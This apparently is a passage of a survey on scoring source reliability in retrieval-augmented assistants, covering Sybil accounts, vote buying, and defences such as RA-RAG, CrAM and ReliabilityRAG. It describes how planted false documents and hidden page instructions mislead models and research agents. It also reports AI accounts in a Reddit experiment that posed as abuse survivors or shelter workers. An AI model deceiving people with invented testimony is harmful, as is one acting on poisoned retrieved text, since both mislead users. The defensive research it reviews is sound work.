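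A certifying authority could prevent people from holding several identities by issuing only one to each person. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this requires a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive. Ford and Strauss suggest "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee gets one online identity.

Someone with many accounts can produce a good record by guessing. Suppose they open 1,024 accounts and have each one answer the same ten yes/no questions with a different combination of answers. One account will get all ten right and, starting from Beta(7,3), reach a score of 0.85. The owner can then delete the rest, and nothing in the remaining account's record will show that its answers were guesses.

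Accounts with a common owner can also appear to corroborate one another. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments. The four accounts commented on the same posts in rapid succession, and the researchers conclude that one person controlled them all. Each account's comments were more varied than usual, so a search for repetitive text would probably have missed them.

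### Bought accounts and bought votes

The owner of a good record can sell it or use it to deceive people. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how a company could buy an old Reddit account, post as a satisfied customer and buy enough votes to attract chatbots for about 40 cents. Reddit asks an account to prove that a person runs it only if Reddit already suspects otherwise.

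Marketers have tried similar methods on a larger scale. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes an experiment by Otterly, a company that tracks how often AI systems mention brands. Otterly set up four Reddit communities and generated artificial engagement in them. AI systems cited the communities 474 times before Reddit removed them.

Long histories do not reliably identify genuine customers. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, analysed 51,129 comments from communities about kitchen knives. For one brand, 5% of the accounts made 31% of the mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with the 8% expected by chance. The accounts that mentioned brands most were on average 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 communities, the same as a comparison group. Vijeh could not tell whether their owners were paid or were just enthusiasts, and neither the age of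 the accounts nor the variety of their posts would have shown which.

Even genuine votes don't show that a claim has been checked. People can vote for a comment because it is funny, kind or early, and few will have tested its advice. If an assistant counted upvotes as right answers in the beta formula, a user who posts popular jokes would soon have a near-perfect score. Southern (2026) reports in *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* that Reddit's own AI search tends to select highly upvoted, formal comments, and that comments about personal experience appear less often. That preference could favour polished answers over reports from people who have done the repair.

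Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), but that figure does not measure how many Reddit misses.

### Invented testimony on r/changemyview

Members of the Reddit community r/changemyview post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts there that posted more than 1,500 comments.

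In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers report that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model chose the best through a knockout tournament. The system posted the winner after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes. In one version of the experiment, a model also guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts and tailored the reply.

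Many of the comments included invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote "as a Black man" and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The model classified 42.9% as claiming an identity and 64.7% as appealing to experience, but only 3.9% as citing formal credentials.

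The accounts earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 9% and 18% of their comments received a delta, compared with 3% for the human baseline. The researchers report that no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers acknowledged breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

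The accounts earned karma for being popular and deltas for being persuasive, whether or not their stories were true. A beta score would not have helped much, because hardly anyone can check whether an unnamed stranger works at a shelter. Even a long record of correct factual answers would be weak evidence for a claim about the author's own life. A named author could at least tell a reporter where to confirm such a claim.

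### Scoring the forum or the account

An assistant could give a whole forum one score or score each account separately. Suppose a forum has ten experts with a reliability of 0.95 and ninety other users with a reliability of 0.65, all posting equally often. The forum's overall reliability is 0.68. If the assistant uses that figure for everyone, it gives an expert's answer only about a quarter of the log-odds weight it should.

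Scoring each account would distinguish the experts, but it requires much more data. Estimating a reliability of about 0.8 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 60 checked claims. In the Wikipedia biography data that Li and colleagues used, the average source made 2.3 claims, and most of those were unchecked. The assistant must also receive the username, which may be missing if it gets only a chunk of the thread.

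As a compromise, the beta formula starts each account at the forum's average and adjusts its score as more of its claims are checked. An account with a long record is therefore scored mostly on that record. An assistant could also set a separate prior for each section of the forum, since the people who answer boiler questions may be more reliable than those who discuss politics.

An account's record on one subject may not predict its accuracy on another. Suppose an account has given thirty right answers about cars, and we want to score its reliability on boilers. If each car answer counts as a fifth of a boiler answer, the record adds six right answers to the Beta(7,3) prior and raises the score to 0.81. Counting the car answers in full would raise it to 0.925. Choosing between these figures requires evidence about how often people who are right about cars are also right about boilers.

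## Adding reliability and credibility scores to retrieval

An assistant can use reliability scores for accounts or sites to choose which documents to give its model, to weight votes between sources, to label documents in the prompt, or to change how much attention the model gives each document. The scores can come from professional raters, agreement between sources, a search engine's ranking or a language model's rating. Their origin largely determines how the assistant handles a source it hasn't seen before.

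### Weighting votes between sources

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies iterative voting to retrieved text. Its system, RA-RAG, searches each source's documents separately. An ordinary system searches everything together, so one unreliable site can fill the results.

For each source it consults, RA-RAG retrieves three documents and prompts a language model to answer the question from those alone, or to reply "I don't know". Models don't always follow this instruction. When Llama 3 8B was given irrelevant documents for questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, it still gave the right answer 26% of the time, evidently from memory, and some other unsupported answer 23% of the time. Counting these answers would credit or blame a source for claims it never made, so RA-RAG uses a separate model, AlignScore, to check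 whether the documents support each answer, and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know". With irrelevant documents, this cut right answers to 4% and other unsupported answers to 5%, while correct answers from factual documents fell only from 96% to 94%.

Next, RA-RAG groups answers that mean the same thing. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. RA-RAG then adds up the weights of the sources in each group and selects the group with the highest total.

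In one of the researchers' examples, the question is when the eighth season of the TV series "Shameless" starts. Three of the six sources have no answer. One gives "November 2018", another "11/2018" and the last "November 2017", which is correct. Once the two matching answers are grouped, a majority vote picks 2018 by two to one. But the two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the source for 2017 has 0.89, so RA-RAG picks 2017 by 4.34 to 1.48.

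RA-RAG estimates these weights before anyone uses the system. It puts a set of fact-checking questions to every source, gives each one a starting weight of 1 and runs the same kind of voting loop as in the boiler example, with these scores and weights:

ŵ = answers that match the winner / answers given

v = Nŵ − 1

Here ŵ is the source's estimated reliability, v is its weight and N is the number of sources, which is also the largest number of different answers they could give. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.6 gives 4.4, a ratio of 1.6. For questions with eight wrong answers, the logarithmic weights have a ratio of 1.7, so the simpler formula is a good approximation. It suits yes/no questions less well, because a source that guesses has a reliability of 0.5 and would get a weight of 3.5 when it should get none.

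Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG queries them from most to least reliable and stops once it has answers from four. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the text processed per question from about 627,000 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources, whether or not they had an answer, gave 68.9% accuracy.

### RA-RAG on simulated and real sources

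Hwang and colleagues built their simulated sources from questions with known answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase Wikipedia passages into true documents, generate nine wrong answers to each question, and write documents supporting those wrong answers. Each source covered 60% of the questions. In one set of tests, reliability varied across sources around an average of 0.6, and RA-RAG beat the ordinary methods. In a harsher set, every source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with nine of these sources.

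| Unreliable sources, out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Vote using true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were usually wrong. The experiment's design helped, because each unreliable source picked at random from nine wrong answers, so two wrong sources agreed only one time in nine. On the web, copying or a popular joke could make wrong sources agree every time. The estimation stage also used 200 questions, which gave about 120 answers from each source, far more than most web sources would supply.

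To test on real sources, the researchers collected claims by two politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged. They also collected posts from a breaking-news account on X and checked those themselves. They turned each claim into a yes/no question, retrieved the top 20 results from Google News and had GPT-4o-mini answer from them. The last column below shows how often a system would be right if it gave every claim by a source that source's more common verdict.

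| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Correct verdicts | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The reliability estimates are close, but verdicts on individual claims can still be wrong. For the X account, 79.5% accuracy means about 50 wrong verdicts. If every post received a verdict, the system judged about 35 true posts false and 15 false posts true, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. Calling every post true would have been only about six percentage points less accurate. Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of other sources on recent posts. The politicians' claims had plenty of coverage, perhaps including PolitiFact's own verdicts.

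The researchers accept that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, which have few references to check against, and suggest using expert knowledge for those. They also note that the scores need regular updates. If someone hacks a reliable account, it will keep its good score until the next update.

The scoring formula has another weakness on obscure subjects. When only one source answers a fact-checking question, its answer counts as correct by default. A site that mostly covers things no other site mentions could therefore get a near-perfect score without any corroboration.

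### Credibility labels in the prompt

An earlier system, by Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, puts a label of high, medium or low credibility before each document in the prompt. The label combines a relevance level R and a source level S, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high), with the document's age T:

credibility = min( max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If news on a subject stays current for two weeks, a highly relevant three-week-old article from a reliable outlet is rated medium instead of high, because it has passed one full threshold. A fake article from an unreliable source gets the lowest label however relevant and recent it is.

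Credibility labels alone helped some models, but not enough. In a multiple-choice news quiz where three-quarters of the articles were fake, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got 23% right without labels, about the same as guessing among four options, and 41% with them. Pan and colleagues therefore trained models to use the labels. They gave questions, labelled documents and the correct answers to GPT-3.5 and had it write explanations that referred to credibility. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these explanations, and a Mistral model trained this way got 61% on the quiz.

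The training labels reflected only how well each document matched the question, so the models had learned to follow a label whatever its basis. This makes the method flexible, but its answers depend heavily on the labels. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents, a trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 34% with labels from the search system and 63% with perfect labels. The general-knowledge tests also used relevance alone, so "high credibility" there meant only that a document matched the question.

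Pan and colleagues argue that labelling documents is better than discarding the doubtful ones, because labels can be wrong. Their main comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since it compares a trained model that was given every document with untrained models that were given only some. When each untrained model was tested with both methods, ChatGPT did better with labels than with discarding on six of seven datasets, but Mistral 7B did so on only two. Replacing the three label levels with finer scores from 0 to 9 lowered accuracy in 12 of 16 comparisons.

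A new source needs a level before this system can label its documents, and none of the three levels is "unknown". Hwang and colleagues object that labels based on reputation don't suit obscure sources, and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee reliability.

### Scaling the model's attention

A language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one by giving it an attention weight. It does this in many parallel components, called attention heads. CrAM, a method that Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, introduce, reduces the weights of tokens from less credible documents, so it needs no training. To find the heads that matter, the researchers use about 100 questions with one false document each. They block that document in one head at a time and measure how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. CrAM then rescales each document's credibility score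 s to a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the attention weights in the chosen heads by it:

(s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B. GPT-3.5 supplied the credibility scores, except in the last row, where the researchers marked the false document themselves.

| What the model received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
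|---|---|---|
| No documents | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| Four Wikipedia passages | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Four passages and one false document | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| The same five, with scores in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| The same five, minus those with low scores | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| The same five, with CrAM | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| The same five, with CrAM and perfect scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

One false document among five made the model less accurate than it was with no documents, and CrAM recovered most of the lost accuracy. On Natural Questions, CrAM with perfect credibility scores was more accurate than the model given only the four clean passages. Deng and colleagues think this happened because some false documents mentioned the correct answer while denying it, as in a claim that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

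The GPT-3.5 scores came from an easy test, in which the model had to tell Wikipedia passages apart from false documents it had written itself in the style of news stories. A score based on a document's content needs no record of the source, so a page from a new site poses no special problem. But the scoring model has to rely on what it already knows, and it probably knows least about rare questions. Hwang and colleagues similarly object that retrieval is supposed to compensate for gaps in a model's knowledge, which makes that knowledge a poor basis for judging what it retrieves.

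CrAM's rescaling also discards the documents' absolute credibility. If four documents score 9, 9, 9 and 8, the last one gets a multiplier of zero, just as a blatant fake would. If there is only one document, or all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Those cases need a separate rule, and the obvious one, leaving the attention weights unchanged, would remove the protection.

### Search rank as a sign of reliability

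Search engines have fought attempts to manipulate their rankings for more than two decades. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that a page's rank is therefore a ready-made reliability signal, which most defences ignore. Their system has a language model answer the question separately from each of ten pages and removes pages that yield no answer. An NLI model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another, and the language model writes the final answer from those pages.

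The system uses rank only to break ties. Suppose five pages contain two such sets of three, one with pages 1, 2 and 3 and the other with pages 1, 2 and 5. The system picks the first because page 3 ranks above page 5. But if the second and third pages agree with each other and contradict the top page, the system drops the top page.

For 50 pages, the system uses rank more directly. It draws 20 random pairs of pages, with each page 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, and gets an answer from each pair. It then looks for the largest consistent set of answers. The top page has about a 10% chance on each draw, while the fiftieth has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 pairs.

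Shen and colleagues tested both versions by hiding instructions to the model in one page. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | No attack | Attack on top page | Attack on last page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, 10 pages | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG, 10 pages | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary RAG, 50 pages | 65.4% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG, 50 pages | 68.6% | 60.8% | 68.6% |

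The method protects well against a single bad page, especially one far down the list. The researchers also prove that the chance of keeping a malicious page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The proof requires that at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and that the NLI model makes few errors. With fewer than five pages, this means that none can be malicious.

Every search result has a rank, even one from a new site, but that rank partly measures relevance, and on an unusual question a false page can come first. Shen and colleagues expect reliability weights on niche queries to be high for the top results and drop sharply after them. This would make the answer depend even more on the first page. If only one page gives an answer, it contradicts no other page, so it passes the filter.

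Two recent papers develop these ideas further. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses feedback to spread trust through a graph of related documents, and uses ReliabilityRAG as a baseline. An unfamiliar page could in principle gain trust from its neighbours in such a graph, unless it is isolated. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reliability to guide the model's chains of reasoning.

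### Ratings of news sites by experts and models

Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) employ people to rate news sites. Their ratings are an obvious basis for a credibility score, but they cover few sites. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) starts from a list of 11,520 sites that combines six sets of expert ratings. Only 7,523 of these appeared in a ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites, so about one ranked site in 730 had a rating. Most of the others are not news sites, but an assistant may still retrieve them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images judge news brands, cautions that MBFC's ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

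Language models could fill the gaps if their ratings were accurate. In the 2025 revision of their study, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web address of each of the 7,523 sites and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model did not know the site. Only 3,077 sites (40.9%) received a rating from all nine models. Models were less likely to rate less popular sites. Larger models declined more often than smaller models from the same company, and the smaller models tended to make more errors.

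For the sites that all nine models rated, the rank correlation averaged 0.50 between a model and the experts and 0.79 between two models (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The models therefore seem to share errors, so asking several of them would add little. Their ratings also favoured liberal outlets.

Some ratings were for the wrong organisation. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Models also rated some sites they had failed to identify. An assistant that used such a rating would have no sign that it was baseless.

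The models date from 2024, and newer ones may know more sites. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt) compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with the views of both experts and political camps. Models can also rate an outlet on more than its name. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias* prompts them with the criteria that professional fact-checkers use, and *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) examines models that look up more information before rating an outlet.

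### Where site ratings help most

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using site ratings on the same questions. Its dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among Google's top ten results. The system looks up each site in MBFC and marks its background as "missing" if MBFC has no rating for it.

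About 80% of the claims are false, so a system that answered "no" to everything would be right about 80% of the time. Majority vote answered "no" to almost every claim. The table therefore reports macro-F1, which penalizes this strategy by averaging the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| How the system used the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Removed sites with low ratings | 66.3 | 71.0 |
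| Added a credibility score to relevance when ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put each site's background in the prompt | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Background information in the prompt helped most, but only by about two points. Ge and colleagues describe a ten-point gain for Llama, but their detailed results don't show it for any prompt tested both with and without backgrounds. Ranking by credibility made the answers worse, probably because a credible site may not have the most useful passage.

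To cover unrated sites, the researchers had a language model search for information about each publisher and write a background report. These reports made no clear difference overall. In a small test, four researchers judged 49% of claims correctly without backgrounds, 50% with MBFC's, and 48% when the machine-written reports were included.

### Sources with no record

These systems treat an unfamiliar source very differently. The table also includes the type-based ranking from *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

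| System | Origin of the score | Where it enters | A source with no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | Agreement with other sources | Choice of sources and weight of votes | Has no estimate until it answers fact-checking questions |
| Pan and colleagues | Relevance, date and source level | Label in the prompt | Needs someone to assign a level |
| CrAM | A model's opinion of the document | Attention weights | Gets a score from the text alone |
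| ReliabilityRAG | Search rank | Choice of documents | Has a rank like any other page |
| Ge and colleagues | MBFC, or a machine-written report | Filter, ranking or prompt | Has a "missing" background, or a report based on a web search |
| *Source-Aware Reranking* | Type of source | Ranking | Gets the prior for its type |

A prior based on the type of source is the most transparent of these defaults, because it does not imply any knowledge of the particular site. It can then be the starting point for a beta score, as with new forum accounts. However, someone still has to classify each site, and the same prior then applies to all of its pages, including any republished satire.

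The choice of default can matter more on rare questions than on common ones. Suppose an engineer adds a ninth source to RA-RAG between updates and leaves it at the starting weight of 1. This weight corresponds to an estimated reliability of 0.22, which would put the new source near the bottom of the list. On a common question, RA-RAG would usually get four answers from higher-ranked sources and never consult it. But if no other source had an answer, the new source's answer would win whatever the source's weight.

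## How language models choose between conflicting sources

Without a scoring system, an assistant's model receives the retrieved pages and has to choose between them if they disagree. Some experiments measure how much a source's name matters by attaching different names to the same claim. Others add a false page to a collection that also contains the truth and count how often it misleads the model.

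### Preferences between invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, the tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth. The model sees both tables and answers A or B. Because Kim is fictional, the model can't know her date of birth from training.

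The sources are also invented. They include government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers in fictional towns, ordinary personal names and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measure a model's preference as a change in probability:

preference for A's source = P(answer A, with source names) − P(answer A, without source names)

Suppose a model gives date A a probability of 0.55 when neither table is labelled with a source, perhaps because it tends to pick the first option. If the probability rises to 0.70 when table A is labelled with the registry's name and table B with a username, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers average this difference over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders.

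All 13 models favoured a table with a named source of any type over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The combined ranking puts government first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply favouring bigger numbers.

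Whether a social media account used a realistic name or an obvious pseudonym mattered much less. People tend to trust an account like @Joshua_Reyes more than one with a typical internet name, but among the models the effect was weak and its direction varied.

In another test, the models could also choose "Can't be answered", which is sensible when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source. Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 4%, with or without source names. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest average probability, 59% without source names and 46% with them.

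A model's stated preferences between sources are a poor guide to its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked every model directly about credibility, covering 15 contrasts between sources. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was significantly stronger than the one in the model's behaviour, and in 38 it went the other way.

The forced choice limits how far these results apply to assistants. Each model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, whereas an assistant writing prose could report both dates and say where each came from. The two answers were also equally plausible, unlike a recipe that includes glue and a real one. Neither date is true, so the experiment cannot show that the preferences do harm, and it is reasonable to favour a civil registry over a stranger on a date of birth.

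### Repetition against authority

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim that appeared more than once, or under more than one name. The last column shows how far, on average, this moved the models' preference towards the social media claim.

| How the social media claim appeared | Accounts | Copies of the table | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
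| Two accounts, each with its own copy | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named above a single copy | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |

Every model favoured social media over government when the social media table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. When the table appeared once with two accounts named above it, the models still favoured government. This is nearly the reverse of how evidence works, since only a second independent account adds corroboration.

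An assistant could create such repetition by accident if its chunks overlap, because the same sentence can then reach the prompt twice from a single page. The experiment used exact copies, so it does not show whether a reworded copy would have as much influence.

The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original order of preference.

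Fine-tuning worked better on the one model they tried, Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimise

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if its answer changes when a table appears twice.

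Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when the two test sources conflicted. When the government conflicted with a table with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the government over the table without repetition also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

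### Preferences between real sources

A model may have learned the reputation attached to a real name during training. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo. They showed each model two versions of the same news story under the names of different outlets and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, which tended to be similar across models.

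The researchers repeated the test with real articles on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that pairs coverage from the political left, centre and right. Showing the outlets' names changed which article the models picked. When the researchers swapped the names, the models often chose by the name rather than the text, so right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the skew.

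Some of these preferences make sense. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others depended on how a source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in 53%, barely above chance, under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A reputable organisation can therefore lose most of its advantage when it is identified by its handle. Khan and colleagues also warn that an impostor could gain trust by imitating a known name.

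Newer models also have source preferences. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It examined pairs of results in which the model picked only one, and one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model picked the worse result a median of 68% of the time across models and subject areas, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. The study tested which items models recommend rather than which claims they believe, so it is only indirect evidence about factual conflicts.

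Song and colleagues also show how training can produce such a preference. They trained three small models on 5,000 choices between two products, each labelled with the name of an invented retailer. One retailer had the better product in 80% of the examples. Afterwards, the models chose that retailer 70–75% of the time even when the two products met the request equally well. After balanced training, they chose it about half the time.

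The source's name also matters more when a page omits information. In a shopping test where the user asked for a certain price but the listings gave none, five models chose the favoured retailer 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings lowered these figures by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the retailer had no bearing on the price changed the figures by at most 1.3 points, while telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap lowered the figures by 7 to 23 points. Replacing a model's assumption about a source may therefore be easier than removing it, but this fix requires knowing which source the model disfavours.

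### One false article among many true ones

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) introduces a benchmark for how often a model ends up with a false answer, which none of the experiments above measures. The benchmark consists of four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. GPT-5 wrote the articles, including some false ones, and 43% of the sites have low credibility by design. Shah and Ozgur then wrote questions with known answers. To remove questions that a model could answer from memory, they asked GPT-5 each one four times without search and dropped those it got right at least twice. This left 587 questions.

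A model could search for up to 100 rounds and read any article in full. In the standard condition, the search engine ranked articles by relevance. In the adversarial condition, it also put one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first set of results, while all other articles stayed available.

One question is about the maximum penalty a fictional law sets for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. Four articles on different sites give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article, on a site styled like a conspiracy blog, gives $8.7 million, cites a nonexistent study, and attributes the lower figure to an earlier draft of the law.

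| Model | Correct, standard search | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results say nothing about the false article.

The models did not search more when sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 searches and page reads per question in the standard condition and 6.6 in the adversarial one. On the question about the penalty, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles on that question, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. Across the benchmark, stated confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply, so a warning based on that confidence would have missed many of these errors.

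The models could have found the true articles, but they failed to compare sources. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly in the standard condition and 93% in the adversarial one. That result comes from only 50 questions in one world, with each question used in both conditions, but it shows that the questions were answerable. The researchers had warned the participants that any source might be unreliable, but they had also prompted the models to be sceptical and to compare several sources.

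Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat the top result as the best evidence. But they tested the false article only in first place, so its confident, specific wording may have mattered more than its position.

### Later tests on research agents

Two benchmarks from July 2026 repeat the idea with newer models. In *DRNOISE* (2026), no document states the correct answer. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must use certificates and delivery records to find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking document that names the wrong supplier.

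| Model | Correct, records only | Correct, with one false document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

With the false document present, GPT-5.4 made 4.5 searches per task, down from 7.1. It retrieved at least one relevant true record in every task, but a complete set of the records it needed in only 16 tasks, down from 45. When the researchers gave it all the records and the false document directly, with no search, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right. GPT-5.4 could therefore usually weigh the evidence, but it stopped collecting evidence once it had found a ready-made answer.

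The apparent source of the false document made some difference. Of the 81 tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved from the records alone in one run, it switched to the false answer in 84% when the document was a trade publication's review, in 83% when it was an official audit report, and still in 54% when it was an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so the wording may account for part of the reduction.

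Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that write long reports. They combined two open-source research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each, and also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. For 100 research tasks, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and counted how many reports adopted it. Across the six open-source combinations, a single false document raised the average share of reports adopting the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

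The next table shows how adoption varied with the form of the documents and the standing of the institution behind them. Each agent had access to three false documents.

| False documents | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
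| Social media post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |
| Research paper, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |

A formal style alone persuaded the agents, and anyone can imitate one. The social media posts came from institutions that looked authoritative, so the results do not show how the agents would treat a pseudonymous user. Gemini's result is less comparable because the researchers had to supply the documents as local files, which it may treat differently from web pages.

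The position of the false documents in the search results had little effect on the open-source agents, which adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. This counts against the idea that the top ranking explains the collapse in *Synthetic Web*, though the agents in that study worked differently. Adding more false documents also had little effect on the open-source agents, whose rate was 58.3% with five, but Gemini's rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

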